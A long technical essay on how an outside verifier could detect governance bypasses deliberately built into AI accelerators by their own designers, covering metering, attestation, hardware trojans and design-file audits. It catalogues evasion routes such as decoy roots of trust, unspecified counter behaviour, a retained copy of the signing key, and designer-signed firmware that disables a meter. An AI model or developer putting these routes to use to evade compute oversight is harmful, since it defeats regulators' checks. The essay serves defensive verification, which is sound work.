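# Detecting Governance Bypasses Built into AI Accelerators by Their Own Designer

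## When the chip's designer is the party being checked

An AI accelerator is a chip that does the arithmetic of training and running AI models quickly. The best-known examples are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Training a leading model occupies thousands of these chips for months. This has made computation attractive to regulate, because regulators can measure it, while there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOPs, single steps of arithmetic) to train. Developers supply that figure themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed the rules in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking it in any of them.

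One proposed remedy is metering, in which the chip counts how much computation it has done. Attestation is a cryptographically signed statement by the chip about its identity, its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) or its meter reading. Attestation depends on a root of trust, the small block of hardware that holds the chip's secret key.

Attestation starts at the factory, which puts a secret key into the chip. The checker gets the matching public key. When the chip starts up, the root of trust verifies the signature on the first piece of firmware before letting it run, and that firmware verifies the next piece. Later, the checker sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip combines it with a hash of its firmware (a short digital fingerprint) and the current meter reading, signs the result and sends it back. The checker verifies the signature and compares the hash with a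 reference value for the approved firmware. Parts of this already exist in commercial products. According to Ansari, Nvidia's H100 has keys in fuses on the chip, a start-up sequence that accepts only signed firmware, and attestation reports that a separate processor checks.

A valid signature shows that a message came from something holding the chip's key, but not that the meter counted every operation. A bypass is any deliberate feature that lets the chip compute without metering or attest to something false, and whoever designs the circuits is best placed to add one. Usually that is a chip company with no stake in what the chip reports. The hard case is a company that designs its own accelerators, runs its own models on them and is itself subject to the rule. Here, "the designer" means that company, and "the verifier" means the outside body that must decide whether to rely on the chip's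 governance features.

### From specification to working chip

A chip begins as a specification of what it must do. Engineers turn this into RTL (register-transfer level), source code that describes the chip's registers, which are small internal stores of data, and the logic between them. RTL reads much like software, and designers buy some of it ready-made from other firms, such as the blocks that handle memory or networking. Software then translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Around this point engineers also add circuits that let the factory test each chip it makes.

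More software then places the gates and routes the wires, producing the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, usually in the GDSII format. This takes a lot of computing power. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how states could check each other's compliance with rules on AI, cites an Amazon figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores running in parallel on one design. Sending the finished layout for manufacture is called tape-out. A mask maker turns the drawing into masks, the stencils a foundry (a contract manufacturer such as TSMC) uses to print the chip in up to about 100 layers. Packaging and testing follow, and the secret keys are commonly added at this stage. Firmware comes last. A small part of it is permanently built into the silicon, and the designer can replace the rest for as long as the chip is in service.

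| Stage | Who could add a bypass | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The designer's architects, by leaving some behaviour undefined | The verifier, on a close reading |
| RTL | Any engineer with write access; a supplier of ready-made blocks | Colleagues who review and test the code; the verifier, if the designer discloses it |
| Netlist | Whoever runs the translation software or edits its output | Anyone holding both files who can prove that netlist and RTL behave identically |
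| Layout | The layout team, in-house or at a contractor | Anyone who can recover the circuit from the drawing and compare it with the netlist |
| Masks and silicon | The mask maker; the foundry; the designer, by sending in a second layout | Anyone with sample chips, the approved layout and an imaging laboratory |
| Packaging, test and key loading | The packaging and test firms; whoever generates the keys | An observer in the room |
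| Firmware | The designer, at any time, through its authority to sign updates | The verifier, by attestation, if the root of trust is sound |

The designer could introduce a bypass in every row of the table, either directly or through the contractors it instructs. It is also normally the main party in the right-hand column, because it holds the design files and has every reason to look for tampering. When the designer itself is being checked, only its employees, its contractors and the verifier remain in that column. Employees may be an important safeguard, since a bypass in the RTL has to get through code review by people who understand the meter. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblower programmes as one of six separate layers of verification, but call their effectiveness unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they stay. The foundry is a weaker safeguard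 than it looks, because even an honest foundry manufactures the design it receives and will reproduce the designer's bypass on every wafer.

### Whom the research on trojans suspects

A hardware trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a circuit. It usually lies dormant until a trigger (an input, an internal state or some event) activates it. Ordinary testing tends to miss it because the testers would have to produce the trigger by chance.

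Engineers have studied how to detect hardware trojans for years, mostly assuming that the designer is the victim. The designer has a clean design, sends it to a foundry or adds a supplier's block that it cannot fully inspect, and wants to know whether anyone has tampered with the chip. Baker and colleagues observe that hardware security researchers often distrust the manufacturer or the firm that assembles and tests the chips. A large fraction of the computer security specialists among their 18 interviewees pointed out that AI verification differs from the threats they usually plan for, because the designer, manufacturer, cloud provider and user may all be working together against the verifier.

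Many detectors compare a suspect chip with a golden reference, a chip or design known to be clean. An honest designer can supply one from its own files. When the designer is the suspect, those files can't be trusted, and a perfect match between silicon and layout shows only that the foundry followed the layout. Defining a trojan as a change to the design also becomes awkward, because a designer who writes the bypass into the first draft of the RTL hasn't changed anything. The verifier has to measure deviations against the specification it approved, so detection depends heavily on that document.

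Threat models from AI governance have the same gap. Ansari sorts adversaries into three tiers. Commercial firms avoiding fees or reporting duties mostly tamper with firmware and disguise their workloads. Well-resourced non-state groups can also carry out selective physical attacks. Only nation states, in this scheme, plant backdoors during design, packaging or manufacture, where they spread through a whole production run. A company that designs its own accelerators has a commercial firm's motives but can plant a backdoor as widely as a nation state can. It also avoids the repeated work that keeps physical attacks rare, because a few lines of RTL go into every chip, whereas edits to finished circuits with an ion beam have to be made one chip at a time.

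Little money has gone into the problem so far. Baker and colleagues wrote that, as of early 2025, most of the specific research challenges they listed were receiving little or no work. The exceptions they named were $4.1 million in funding in 2024 for one family of proposed devices that would sit next to AI chips and enforce rules on them, and an expected $2–10 million more for hardware mechanisms in general.

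### Two checks instead of one

The RAND study's main point about untrusted designers, made in an appendix, is that the verifier must establish both that the manufactured hardware, or at least its security module, matches the design that the designer disclosed and that the disclosed design is free of backdoors. In research that assumes a trusted designer, the verifier only has to establish that the hardware matches the design.

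Checking that a finished chip matches its claimed design means imaging its layers, confirming that they agree with the claimed layout, and confirming that the layout agrees with the claimed netlist. Chip companies already use laboratory methods for this to analyse failures and fight patent cases. But Baker and colleagues say it is still an open problem to decide whether a scanned layout corresponds to a given piece of source code. To check the design itself, they suggest formal verification (mathematical proof that a design has a stated property), attack exercises by outside experts, and conventional test cases, all of which they describe as technically ambitious. Their appendix is much more concrete about matching a chip to its design than about showing that the design can be trusted.

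Distrust of the designer also undermines three things that a verifier would normally take from it without a second thought:

- Keys. The designer ordinarily signs firmware updates, so it can sign a dishonest one. Baker and colleagues conclude that the verifier needs a secure way to revoke keys, and that somebody has to make sure the chip's own keys were secret from the start.
- Reference values. A firmware hash means something only next to the hash of approved firmware, and that second number usually comes from the designer. They propose that the two sides produce it together, by emulating a compliant start-up on a system that keeps the designer's code confidential.
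- Performance figures. An outside estimate of how much a chip has computed starts from its rated speed, and the designer could misstate it. The verifier can compare the chip with devices it already knows, or derive the true figure by scanning the circuit for its operations per clock cycle and measuring the clock from its electromagnetic emissions.

Firmware is also difficult to check because it takes part in measuring itself, so malicious firmware might conceal its own properties, much as a compromised compiler can hide that it was tampered with. The suggested remedy is to scan the memory that holds the first piece of firmware, so that the chain of checks starts from something the verifier has physically inspected.

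Baker and colleagues say the heaviest hardware precautions are needed when an untrusted supplier provides the chip and the party under inspection runs it. A verifier that runs the hardware itself has extra ways to stop anyone from triggering a trojan. Here the designer built the chip and also chooses all its inputs, so it can deliver a trigger whenever it likes.

The paper says these obstacles may be resolvable, but that in the near term, without a major effort, on-chip mechanisms will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair and that let the operator get around them. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. On-chip features are worth the trouble only because they can observe the chip's code and data directly, while other methods infer the chip's behaviour from power draw, network traffic or the testimony of staff.

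### The forms a bypass can take

The textbook bypass is added logic, such as extra gates that stop the meter or alter what gets signed. These gates are present in the RTL, the netlist and the silicon, so an inspection at any of those levels could find them. An undocumented test mode is harder to judge. Every large chip has circuits that let the factory read and set its internal state, and a designer who leaves one usable after the chip ships can offer an innocent explanation. Some bypasses need no extra circuits. If the specification doesn't define what the meter does in some unusual state, the RTL can implement any behavior there and still conform, so a verifier who tests only for conformity will pass it.

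A designer can leave the meter intact but weaken the cryptography used to sign its readings. If the designer kept a copy of the secret key, or can predict the random numbers used to generate it, something other than the chip can produce valid attestations. Imaging the chip cannot reveal a copied key, because the copy is stored elsewhere. Inspectors have to examine how the keys were generated and who was present.

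Firmware can also override a governance mechanism whose circuits work correctly. The H100 already has counters for FLOPs, instructions, memory accesses, data traffic and power, which Ansari considers the cheapest starting point for a governance meter but also the weakest against an adversary. Nvidia built them for debugging, and firmware can access them. Even a correct counter is of little use if other code on the chip can reset it or misreport its value. Attestation should reveal altered firmware, but only if the verifier has a correct reference value.

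The verifier may also examine the wrong object. A decoy root of trust is a real security block, perhaps an open-source one that many people have audited, that has no effective control over the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues raise this possibility as a caution about open-source designs, since the verifier has to confirm that the block works as part of the chip as well as that it is present. The designer could also produce a second variant of the chip, so that the units that reach the verifier's laboratory match the approved design while others in the data centre have a different layout. Examining the samples carefully does not help unless the verifier also controls how they were chosen.

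Many of these bypasses could pass for honest mistakes. According to Intel's own count, quoted in the RAND study, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies in 2024. So a verifier who finds a vulnerability in a meter has not yet shown that it is a bypass, because a bypass is deliberate.

### In-house chips and governance features in late 2026

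Google has designed its own accelerators for longer than any other frontier developer. In *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, its infrastructure chief, Vahdat (2026), counts eight generations of TPU over more than a decade and four new TPU systems in a single year. Google trains and serves its Gemini models on TPUs, so an inspection of those models would be a check on the chip's designer. It also sells TPU capacity to nearly 100 customers, including other frontier labs, and has recently begun to let customers install TPUs in their own data centres. If one of those labs were inspected, Google would be an ordinary supplier, so the same chip can need quite different levels of suspicion depending on who is running it.

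The TPU 8tx, due in 2027, encrypts sensitive data on the chip for confidential computing, according to Slashdot's *Google Unveils Two New Specialized AI Chips* (2026). Confidential computing uses hardware isolation to protect a customer's data from the company that operates the machine, and attestation to show the customer that the isolation is on. Customers ordinarily trust the chip's designer. A verifier checking Google could reuse much of this technology but could not assume that the designer is trustworthy.

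OpenAI joined the list on 24 June 2026 with Jalapeño, an accelerator for inference (running models that are already trained), which it built with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI says the chip went from design to production in nine months and that its own models sped up the work. The news agency ANI reported in *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026) that deployment in gigawatt-scale data centres was to start by the end of 2026. This pace is difficult for an auditor because a nine-month review would finish with the next generation already under way, and an audit of one generation applies to the next only where the circuits stay the same.

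Mitchell notes in *OpenAI's First Custom AI Chip 'Jalapeño' Built With Broadcom* (2026) that Broadcom has also worked with Google on TPUs, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have invested in custom AI chips. A contractor like Broadcom is outside the designer's company but may see parts of the design, so it could serve as a witness, though it could lose large contracts by speaking up.

No verifier could audit a governance-grade meter on these chips today, because nobody has a working prototype of one. Ansari rates 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale and places on-chip metering on the third step, "requires R&D", which means a plausible idea without a prototype. The paper includes an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, which would then take another four years to spread widely. Counting from the paper's publication in April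 2026, they would be widespread between late 2031 and 2034. Ansari rates attestation near-term where it builds on existing commercial features, but "requires R&D" where it has to withstand a determined state with physical access to the chip. The delay leaves time to design a meter for inspection, which is far easier than inspecting one that wasn't designed for it.

The governance feature now in use guards against misuse by the chip designer's customers, rather than by the designer. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require non-US "neoclouds", which mostly rent out GPUs to AI developers, to run its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies the identity and location of GPUs. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that Nvidia will keep checking customers' sites after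 shipment. That is a small share of the total, since Nvidia shipped nearly four million such GPUs in 2023 alone, by an estimate in the RAND study. The tool is software, was largely optional until now, and supports audits by the US Commerce Department, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

Nvidia's tool estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, as EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply limits how far away the chip can be. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia has not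 said when the tracking requirement will start.

In this arrangement, Nvidia checks its own customers. They did not design the chip and cannot rewrite its RTL, so they can only interfere with software, networks or the hardware they hold. Nvidia has good reason to want customers who cheat caught, because it is under pressure in Washington over smuggled chips. The Commerce Department can rely on Nvidia's hardware and keys because Nvidia is not suspected of moving the GPUs. If the department wanted to know what Nvidia computes on its own machines, the same tool would give it little more than Nvidia's own assurance.

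## Stating what the chip must do and what the verifier may see

A verifier that doesn't want to rely on the designer's word must first write down what has to be true of the chip. "Nobody can avoid the meter" is the right aim, but it is too vague to test because it doesn't name the circuits involved or define what they count.

### An example accelerator and four claims

One example is a toy accelerator with five parts. A command queue holds instructions waiting to run, such as an order to multiply two matrices. An arithmetic array carries them out. A counter records how many operations the array has performed, and a usage budget stores how many more it may perform. A signing block, which is the chip's root of trust, holds a secret key and uses it to sign the counter's readings.

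The budget can follow the rules that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes for chips that need regular permission to run. The budget is zero when the chip powers on, rises by a set amount when the chip receives a valid licence (a signed permission from an authority), and falls by one with each operation. The array stops when the budget is zero.

Let a(t) be the number of operations the array performs in clock cycle t, and C(t) the counter's value at the start of that cycle. The aim then becomes four claims:

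1. Every operation counts. If a(t) > 0, then C(t+1) = C(t) + a(t). A second route from the queue to the array, one that misses the counter, would break this claim.
2. Nothing else changes the count. If a(t) = 0, then C(t+1) = C(t). A debugging command that rewinds the counter would break it.
3. The signed report carries the true count. If the signing block signs a reading v in cycle t, then v = C(t). This fails if the block reads a copy of the count that firmware can overwrite.
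4. No mode suspends these rules. Claims 1 to 3 hold in every cycle, whether the chip is starting up, running normally, saving power, under factory test, in debugging or updating its firmware.

None of the claims mentions a trojan or a trigger. Polian, Becker and Regazzoni point out in *Trojans in Early Design Steps* that it is extremely hard to prove the absence of a misbehaviour nobody has thought of. With a rule about what the counter must always do, the verifier doesn't have to guess how the designer might have broken the counter. The claims don't cover two conditions that must hold outside the chip: nobody else may have a copy of the signing key, and the designer must have no unmetered chips elsewhere.

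The chip must keep its count in non-volatile memory, because losing the count when the power goes off would destroy the evidence. The budget can safely reset to zero, because that removes the operator's permission to run.

A verifier that issues the licences also gets a rough check on the budget, because a counter reading above the total it has licensed would show that the budget had failed. The check would miss any computation that bypassed both the counter and the budget, because the counter would not record it.

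### How a specification can hide a bypass

The claims depend on how their terms are defined. For example, multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. An engineer might instead count 64 combined multiply-and-add steps, or count each of those steps as two operations and get 128. A designer could defend a meter that reports any of these figures. The largest is twice the smallest, so the choice of definition could determine whether a count near a legal threshold falls above or below it.

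The specification also needs to settle the size of the counter. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, put the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 at 1.98 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second. At that speed, a 64-bit counter fills up in about two hours and 35 minutes. If the specification doesn't say what happens then, the designer may let the counter roll over to zero, and a daily reading would leave out most of the day's operations. A 96-bit counter, the size they allow for, would take more than a million years to fill.

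Neither gap would show up in the usual checks, which compare one stage of the design with an earlier one. These checks can catch a tampered netlist because it no longer matches the RTL, but when the loophole is in the specification, the RTL, netlist, layout and silicon all contain it and so match each other. Polian and colleagues call this kind of trojan almost impossible to detect, and say research had largely left the possibility unexplored.

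They also describe less direct uses of the specification. Someone could add a debugging port to it, an extra block that looks like an ordinary feature, or a reason for a certain circuit to be idle nearly all the time. Some trojan detectors look for circuits that rarely switch on, but an analyst who found this one would see that its idleness matched the specification and investigate no further.

The remedies they suggest are formal specification languages, which allow software to check stated properties, and a careful review by the whole design team. A team review gives little assurance when the whole team works for the designer under suspicion. The verifier must therefore help write the specification, and must join early, because the first draft has no trusted version to compare it with. Once a version has been approved, anyone can compare later drafts with it.

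The verifier can write just the metering part of the specification (the four claims, the definition of an operation, and the list of modes) and leave speed, memory and the instruction set to the designer, as long as the metering part prevails in any conflict.

It can then test that part for gaps, for example by listing every combination of conditions in a table and filling in what the counter does in each. Any blank cell is a gap. The toy accelerator has six modes, a queue that is empty or not, and a budget that is zero or not, which gives 24 combinations, few enough to check by hand.

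A harder test is whether two chips could both satisfy the specification and still report different counts for the same work. If they could, the specification does not fully define the meter's behaviour. Polian and colleagues mention methods that try to describe a circuit's entire behaviour through a complete set of properties, and think these methods might become practical in future. Doing that for a meter should be much easier than for a whole accelerator.

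### Three kinds of meter and how much each asks the verifier to trust

Ansari sorts the published proposals for on-chip metering into three architectures, which differ in how much of the designer's hardware the verifier must trust.

Petrie's design scatters up to 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each has fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Each block generates a random number, waits for a licence signed for that number, and keeps its own allowance. It also does a small job the chip needs, such as steering data left or right, and stops when the allowance runs out. To unlock a finished chip, someone would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

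This redundancy protects much less against the designer, because if all the blocks come from the same RTL, a bypass in one will be present in all of them. Petrie proposes mixing several block designs on each chip so that no single vulnerability compromises the whole. One variant numbers its licences instead of relying on random numbers, because the integrity of a random number generator is difficult to verify.

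Although the circuit to study is small, the verifier would have to search a very large chip. An operator might find work the chip can do that bypasses every block. To counter this, Petrie proposes auditing the layout to confirm that several blocks gate every path for computation and data.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) concentrate the trusted hardware in one place. The first full proposal, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), puts a separate processor between the accelerator and the outside world. Both sit in an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator if anyone tampers with it. The processor's design would be open source, and a quorum of agreed parties would have to sign each firmware update.

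Petrie and Aarne call this part the guarantee processor. In the version they recommend for stronger guarantees, all data and instructions pass through a component that the guarantee processor controls, so it can treat the accelerator as a black box. To guard against a backdoor in the guarantee processor, they suggest installing several from different manufacturers and comparing their outputs.

The accelerator can't be entirely a black box, though, because the guarantee processor can monitor what goes in and out but also needs a count of the operations performed inside. Petrie and Aarne suggest getting this count from the accelerator's own performance counters, the instructions sent to it, or its power use. But the designer built the counters and defined what the instructions do, and power use gives only an approximation. The guarantee processor could also recompute random samples of the results,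 which would expose false results but not extra operations.

FlexHEG offers a way to count operations across many chips. This matters because legal thresholds apply to a model, and thousands of chips contribute to one. Each guarantee processor attaches a log to outgoing data, listing every chip that could have influenced the data and how many operations each had performed. The receiver merges this log with its own, keeping the higher count for each chip.

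Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total would reach 5,000 because it would count the first chip's work twice. A log with a separate entry for each chip would give the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the log would be about 30 megabytes.

Ansari says it is an open engineering question how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through one processor. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that the encryption alone would take about 3% of an H100's computing power for its fast links to other chips and 11% for its memory traffic.

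Existing performance counters need no new silicon, but they require the most trust. Firmware can access them, so the verifier has to trust that firmware and every processor core that can run it. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU has 10 to 40 such cores, some of which form a system processor with full access to the GPU. Ansari would use existing counters for domestic regulation, where providers cooperate, and enclosed guarantee processors for international verification. That division doesn't suit a company that designs its own chips, because it may not cooperate even with domestic regulators.

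| Architecture | What the verifier must trust | What it must establish about the rest of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Many small licensing blocks | A few small block designs | Every path for computation and data runs through several blocks |
| One guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | One small processor, its firmware and the enclosure | No data enters or leaves by another route, and the operation count has an honest source |
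| Existing performance counters | The counters, the cores that can reach them and all their firmware | Nothing else on the chip can reset or misreport the counters |

Petrie and Aarne note that spreading governance hardware deeply through an accelerator makes it harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. A verifier that suspects the designer more than it fears later tampering is therefore better served by a separate processor that it can examine on its own.

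### The decoy problem

All three architectures can fail without any fault in the security hardware. Suppose the toy accelerator's signing block is a published design that experts have examined for years. The verifier images the block and finds that it matches the design perfectly, and the block's signatures are valid. But the chip has a second arithmetic array, and the counter is connected only to the first, so the report is false even though the signing block works as designed. This is the decoy that Baker and colleagues warn about.

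To rule out a bypass around the block, the verifier has to check the block's connections in both directions. All the activity the block is supposed to measure must reach it, and the rest of the chip must be unable to run without its approval. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module with this kind of control. The module would stop the chip from operating unless the firmware and, where required, the operating licence were valid and up to date.

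A simple first test is to let the budget run out and see whether the array stops. But a decoy could pass this test by stopping the array in every situation except one that the designer has reserved. The wiring is better evidence. In a copy of the netlist, the verifier can delete the gate that the budget controls and search for any remaining route by which commands could reach the array. Any such route, including one from the test circuits, needs an explanation.

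Some designs make this search easier. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019) deals with chips assembled from chiplets, which are small separate chips that share a package. It places the root of trust in the interposer, the base layer that connects the chiplets. All traffic between chiplets or with the outside must physically pass through the root of trust, which allows or blocks each transaction. The verifier can then concentrate on one layer when looking for stray connections, although arithmetic that stays within a single chiplet can't be monitored from the interposer.

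Petrie places essential logic inside each security block, next to the circuits that check the licence. The chip can't use that logic without the block, but the verifier still has to make sure the logic isn't duplicated elsewhere.

### Signed firmware and the RTX 3060

Even a well-connected block may depend on code that the designer can replace. In early 2021 Nvidia began selling the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming graphics card, with a limiter meant to deter cryptocurrency miners. According to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021), the limiter detected typical mining work and slowed the chip, halving its mining efficiency.

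Nvidia told reporters that the limiter was "not just a driver thing". Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* explained that it relied on a secure handshake between the chip, the card's firmware and the driver, which is the software through which a computer controls the card.

That March, Nvidia itself undid the limiter by giving developers a test driver, version 470.05, through Microsoft's Windows Insider programme. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reported that the driver lacked the complete limiter code. Notebookcheck reported mining speeds of 45 to 50 million hashes a second with this driver, against 25 million with the limiter working. Users didn't have to modify anything. TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* quoted a company spokesman as saying that the driver "inadvertently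 included code used for internal development". Nvidia withdrew the driver, but people could still download copies.

A secure handshake can keep out code from outsiders, but this code came from Nvidia. A meter whose designer signs its firmware would have the same weakness. The verifier can use a valid signature to identify who released the code, but not to learn what the code does.

Petrie's earlier *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed a licensing scheme that runs entirely in firmware. It relies on chips that verify firmware signatures, block rollback to older versions and have secure permanent memory. These features protect the scheme from the chip's users, but they do not stop the designer from signing an update that disables it. The verifier must therefore examine every version the designer signs, including builds meant only for internal use.

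A rule against old firmware should follow the order in which the verifier approved each version, not the version numbers. When Nvidia repaired its Ethereum throttle, it required driver 466.27 or newer on cards shipped from mid-May 2021, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*. That driver was newer than the faulty one but had a lower number, so a chip that only compared numbers would have kept accepting the faulty driver. The new requirement also did not affect cards already sold.

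Under FlexHEG, no company could release such an update alone. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a change to the whole system might need a supermajority of the agreed parties, while a smaller majority could adjust a setting within a fixed range.

The approved firmware must also stay in place between checks. Baker and colleagues note that hardware often includes an option to disable secure boot, the start-up sequence that accepts only signed firmware. They suggest, among other measures, a counter that can only go up and that advances every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware.

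### What access to demand and how to protect trade secrets

Each item a verifier asks for should have a purpose that it can explain to the designer.

| Access | What the verifier uses it for |
|---|---|
| RTL, including everything that can reach the array, the counter or the signing block | Checking the four claims in the source code |
| A full list of test and debugging modes, and how the factory locks them | Checking that no mode suspends the rules |
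| Netlist | Searching for routes around the meter; confirming that the gates follow the RTL |
| Layout | Confirming that the drawing matches the netlist; providing the reference for imaging |
| Boot code | Inspecting the first code that runs, which nobody can patch if it is built into the silicon |
| Every signed firmware version, with its source code | Finding releases that can alter, hide or bypass the count |
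| Sample chips that the verifier picks | Comparing finished chips with the layout |

Shavit argued in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that designers should make their security features legible to outsiders who may not trust them. A designer will still object to much of this list, because the files contain years of expensive work that competitors would want to see. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, includes preventing leaks of sensitive intellectual property among the open challenges.

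The designer could publish the governance circuits and keep the rest private. Baker and colleagues list this kind of openness among several ways to disclose a design, and they give reasons why disclosure may hurt less than companies fear. Outside scrutiny can increase customers' confidence in a product's security. Thieves have also reportedly taken much of the intellectual property in leading AI chips already, though this will not persuade a company that believes its own secrets are safe.

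For files that must stay private, the two sides could adapt an arrangement that Baker and colleagues describe for examining AI workloads. The verifier supplies and runs the computers in a closed room, while the designer controls the space around the room, supervises the work and limits how much information leaves. For a chip review, the output could be just a pass or fail for each claim and a hash of every file examined, so that nobody can later swap in a different file.

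Baker and colleagues caution that confidential computing, which might otherwise do the same job without the room, is secure only on hardware the verifier already has other reasons to trust. That excludes the accelerators under review.

The choice of meter also affects how much the designer must reveal. Petrie and Aarne expect their arrangement to need less information from accelerator designers, because the guarantee processor depends less on the accelerator's internals. Petrie's scattered blocks, by contrast, need an audit of the whole layout.

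Redaction works badly with either, because the verifier is trying to show that no other route exists, and one could be in the redacted part. If the designer won't show the inside of its memory controller, for example, the verifier needs at least a complete list of the wires going in and out. It should mark any claim that depends on what the controller does with those wires as unchecked.

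## Auditing the design files

Once the designer has handed over the files, the verifier has to find any route to the arithmetic or the count that would break the four claims. Software can do much of the searching, but its results mean little until the verifier knows exactly which files it is examining and what each part of the chip is for. The audit therefore begins by establishing both.

### The audit, from hashes to leftover logic

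The verifier first computes a hash of every file with a standard function such as SHA-256, and both sides sign the list of hashes. The chip's source code (RTL) often contains switches that add or remove whole blocks, so the same code can produce different circuits depending on the settings. The list therefore has to cover the build scripts, the settings, the suppliers' ready-made blocks, the library of standard gates and the version of each design tool, as well as the source code. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this on a small scale in *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, hashing the gate library and the 16 netlists in their experiment and recording every repair they made to a file. The verifier should then build the netlist itself from the listed files, because a file that isn't used in the build provides no evidence about the chip.

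Next, the verifier maps every route into the arithmetic array and the counter. Software can trace these routes backwards, gate by gate, from the wires that enter the array until it reaches a pin, a memory or a register that firmware can write. For the example accelerator, the map should be short, with commands reaching the array only from the queue and only through the gate that the budget controls. Because a counter stops counting when its clock stops, the counter's map must include its clock, reset and power lines as well as its data inputs.

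*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan et al., 2026) applies this kind of mapping to one module of the open-source NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA). Configuration requests enter the chip through this module, which can pass them on to 17 units, including some that move data to and from memory. Language-model agents listed what was worth protecting, described the threat and wrote tests, which then ran in simulation. The module accepted all 31 test requests; 30 reached a unit, and the other went to an address with no unit behind it. Requests have no field that identifies the sender, so the module cannot refuse a request based on who sent it.

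Hasan and colleagues don't claim that this makes NVDLA exploitable, because a chip that includes the module may filter requests before they reach it. Similarly, if requests through such a module can change the settings of a meter's counter, an auditor has to read the counter's code and also establish who can send those requests.

The verifier also compiles its own list of test and debug modes from the code and compares it with the designer's. For each mode, it records how the chip enters the mode, what the mode can read or change, how the factory locks it, and who could unlock it again. A mode that appears only on the verifier's list is a serious finding, even if the designer has a good explanation.

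Legitimate test circuits can look like triggers. In *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance*, Hallman, Landoll and colleagues scanned 90 RTL designs for suspicious code. One false alarm came from the controller of a test access port, a standard debugging interface. The controller takes control actions when it receives a specific sequence of inputs. Only documentation distinguishes this from a trigger, so it has to exist before the scan.

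Finally, the verifier traces the remaining logic to a stated purpose, which counts only if it appears in a part of the specification that the verifier approved. Hallman and colleagues note that safety-critical projects already require engineers to tie all RTL code to a requirement, justify it in some other way or remove it. Applying this rule takes a lot of work. Besides possible triggers, their scan reported up to 2,500 "reliability issues", such as dead or redundant code. Most such code is probably left over from earlier versions, but they argue that a rigorous assessment can't ignore it, since someone could exploit it at a later stage of the design.

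### How much there is to read

An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, while one of the small security blocks in Petrie's proposal has fewer than 40,000. At four transistors per simple gate, that is about 20 billion gates for the chip and about 10,000 for the block. These counts overstate the difference in auditing work, because much of an accelerator is memory and much of the rest is repeated circuitry. The H100 has more than a hundred copies of its main compute unit, all from the same RTL.

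The number of lines of source code is a better guide to the work, but chip companies rarely publish it. Suppose an accelerator has two million lines of RTL and an engineer can carefully review 150 lines an hour. Reading everything once would take about 13,000 hours, which is roughly seven years for one engineer or four months for a team of 20. Four months is nearly half of the nine months OpenAI says it needed to design Jalapeño. At the same rate, one engineer could review a 40,000-line security block in about seven weeks.

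A verifier that reads only the security block would miss the decoy problem, in which the block is sound but has no real control over the chip. A sensible compromise is to read the block, everything on the two maps and all the test circuits, and to leave the rest to automated search. This works only if the maps are complete, so the verifier should make them with its own software.

### Searching for circuits that hardly ever matter

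A trojan that stays dormant through months of testing must depend on something that almost never happens. Several search methods therefore look for logic that makes little or no difference to the chip's behaviour, and they don't need a golden reference.

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced unused-circuit identification (UCI). UCI simulates the design on a set of test cases and compares pairs of signals in which the second depends on the first. If the two signals match in every test, a plain wire could have replaced the logic between them in those tests, so UCI reports that logic as suspicious. The wider system, BlueChip, removed such logic and used software to do its job if the chip turned out to need it.

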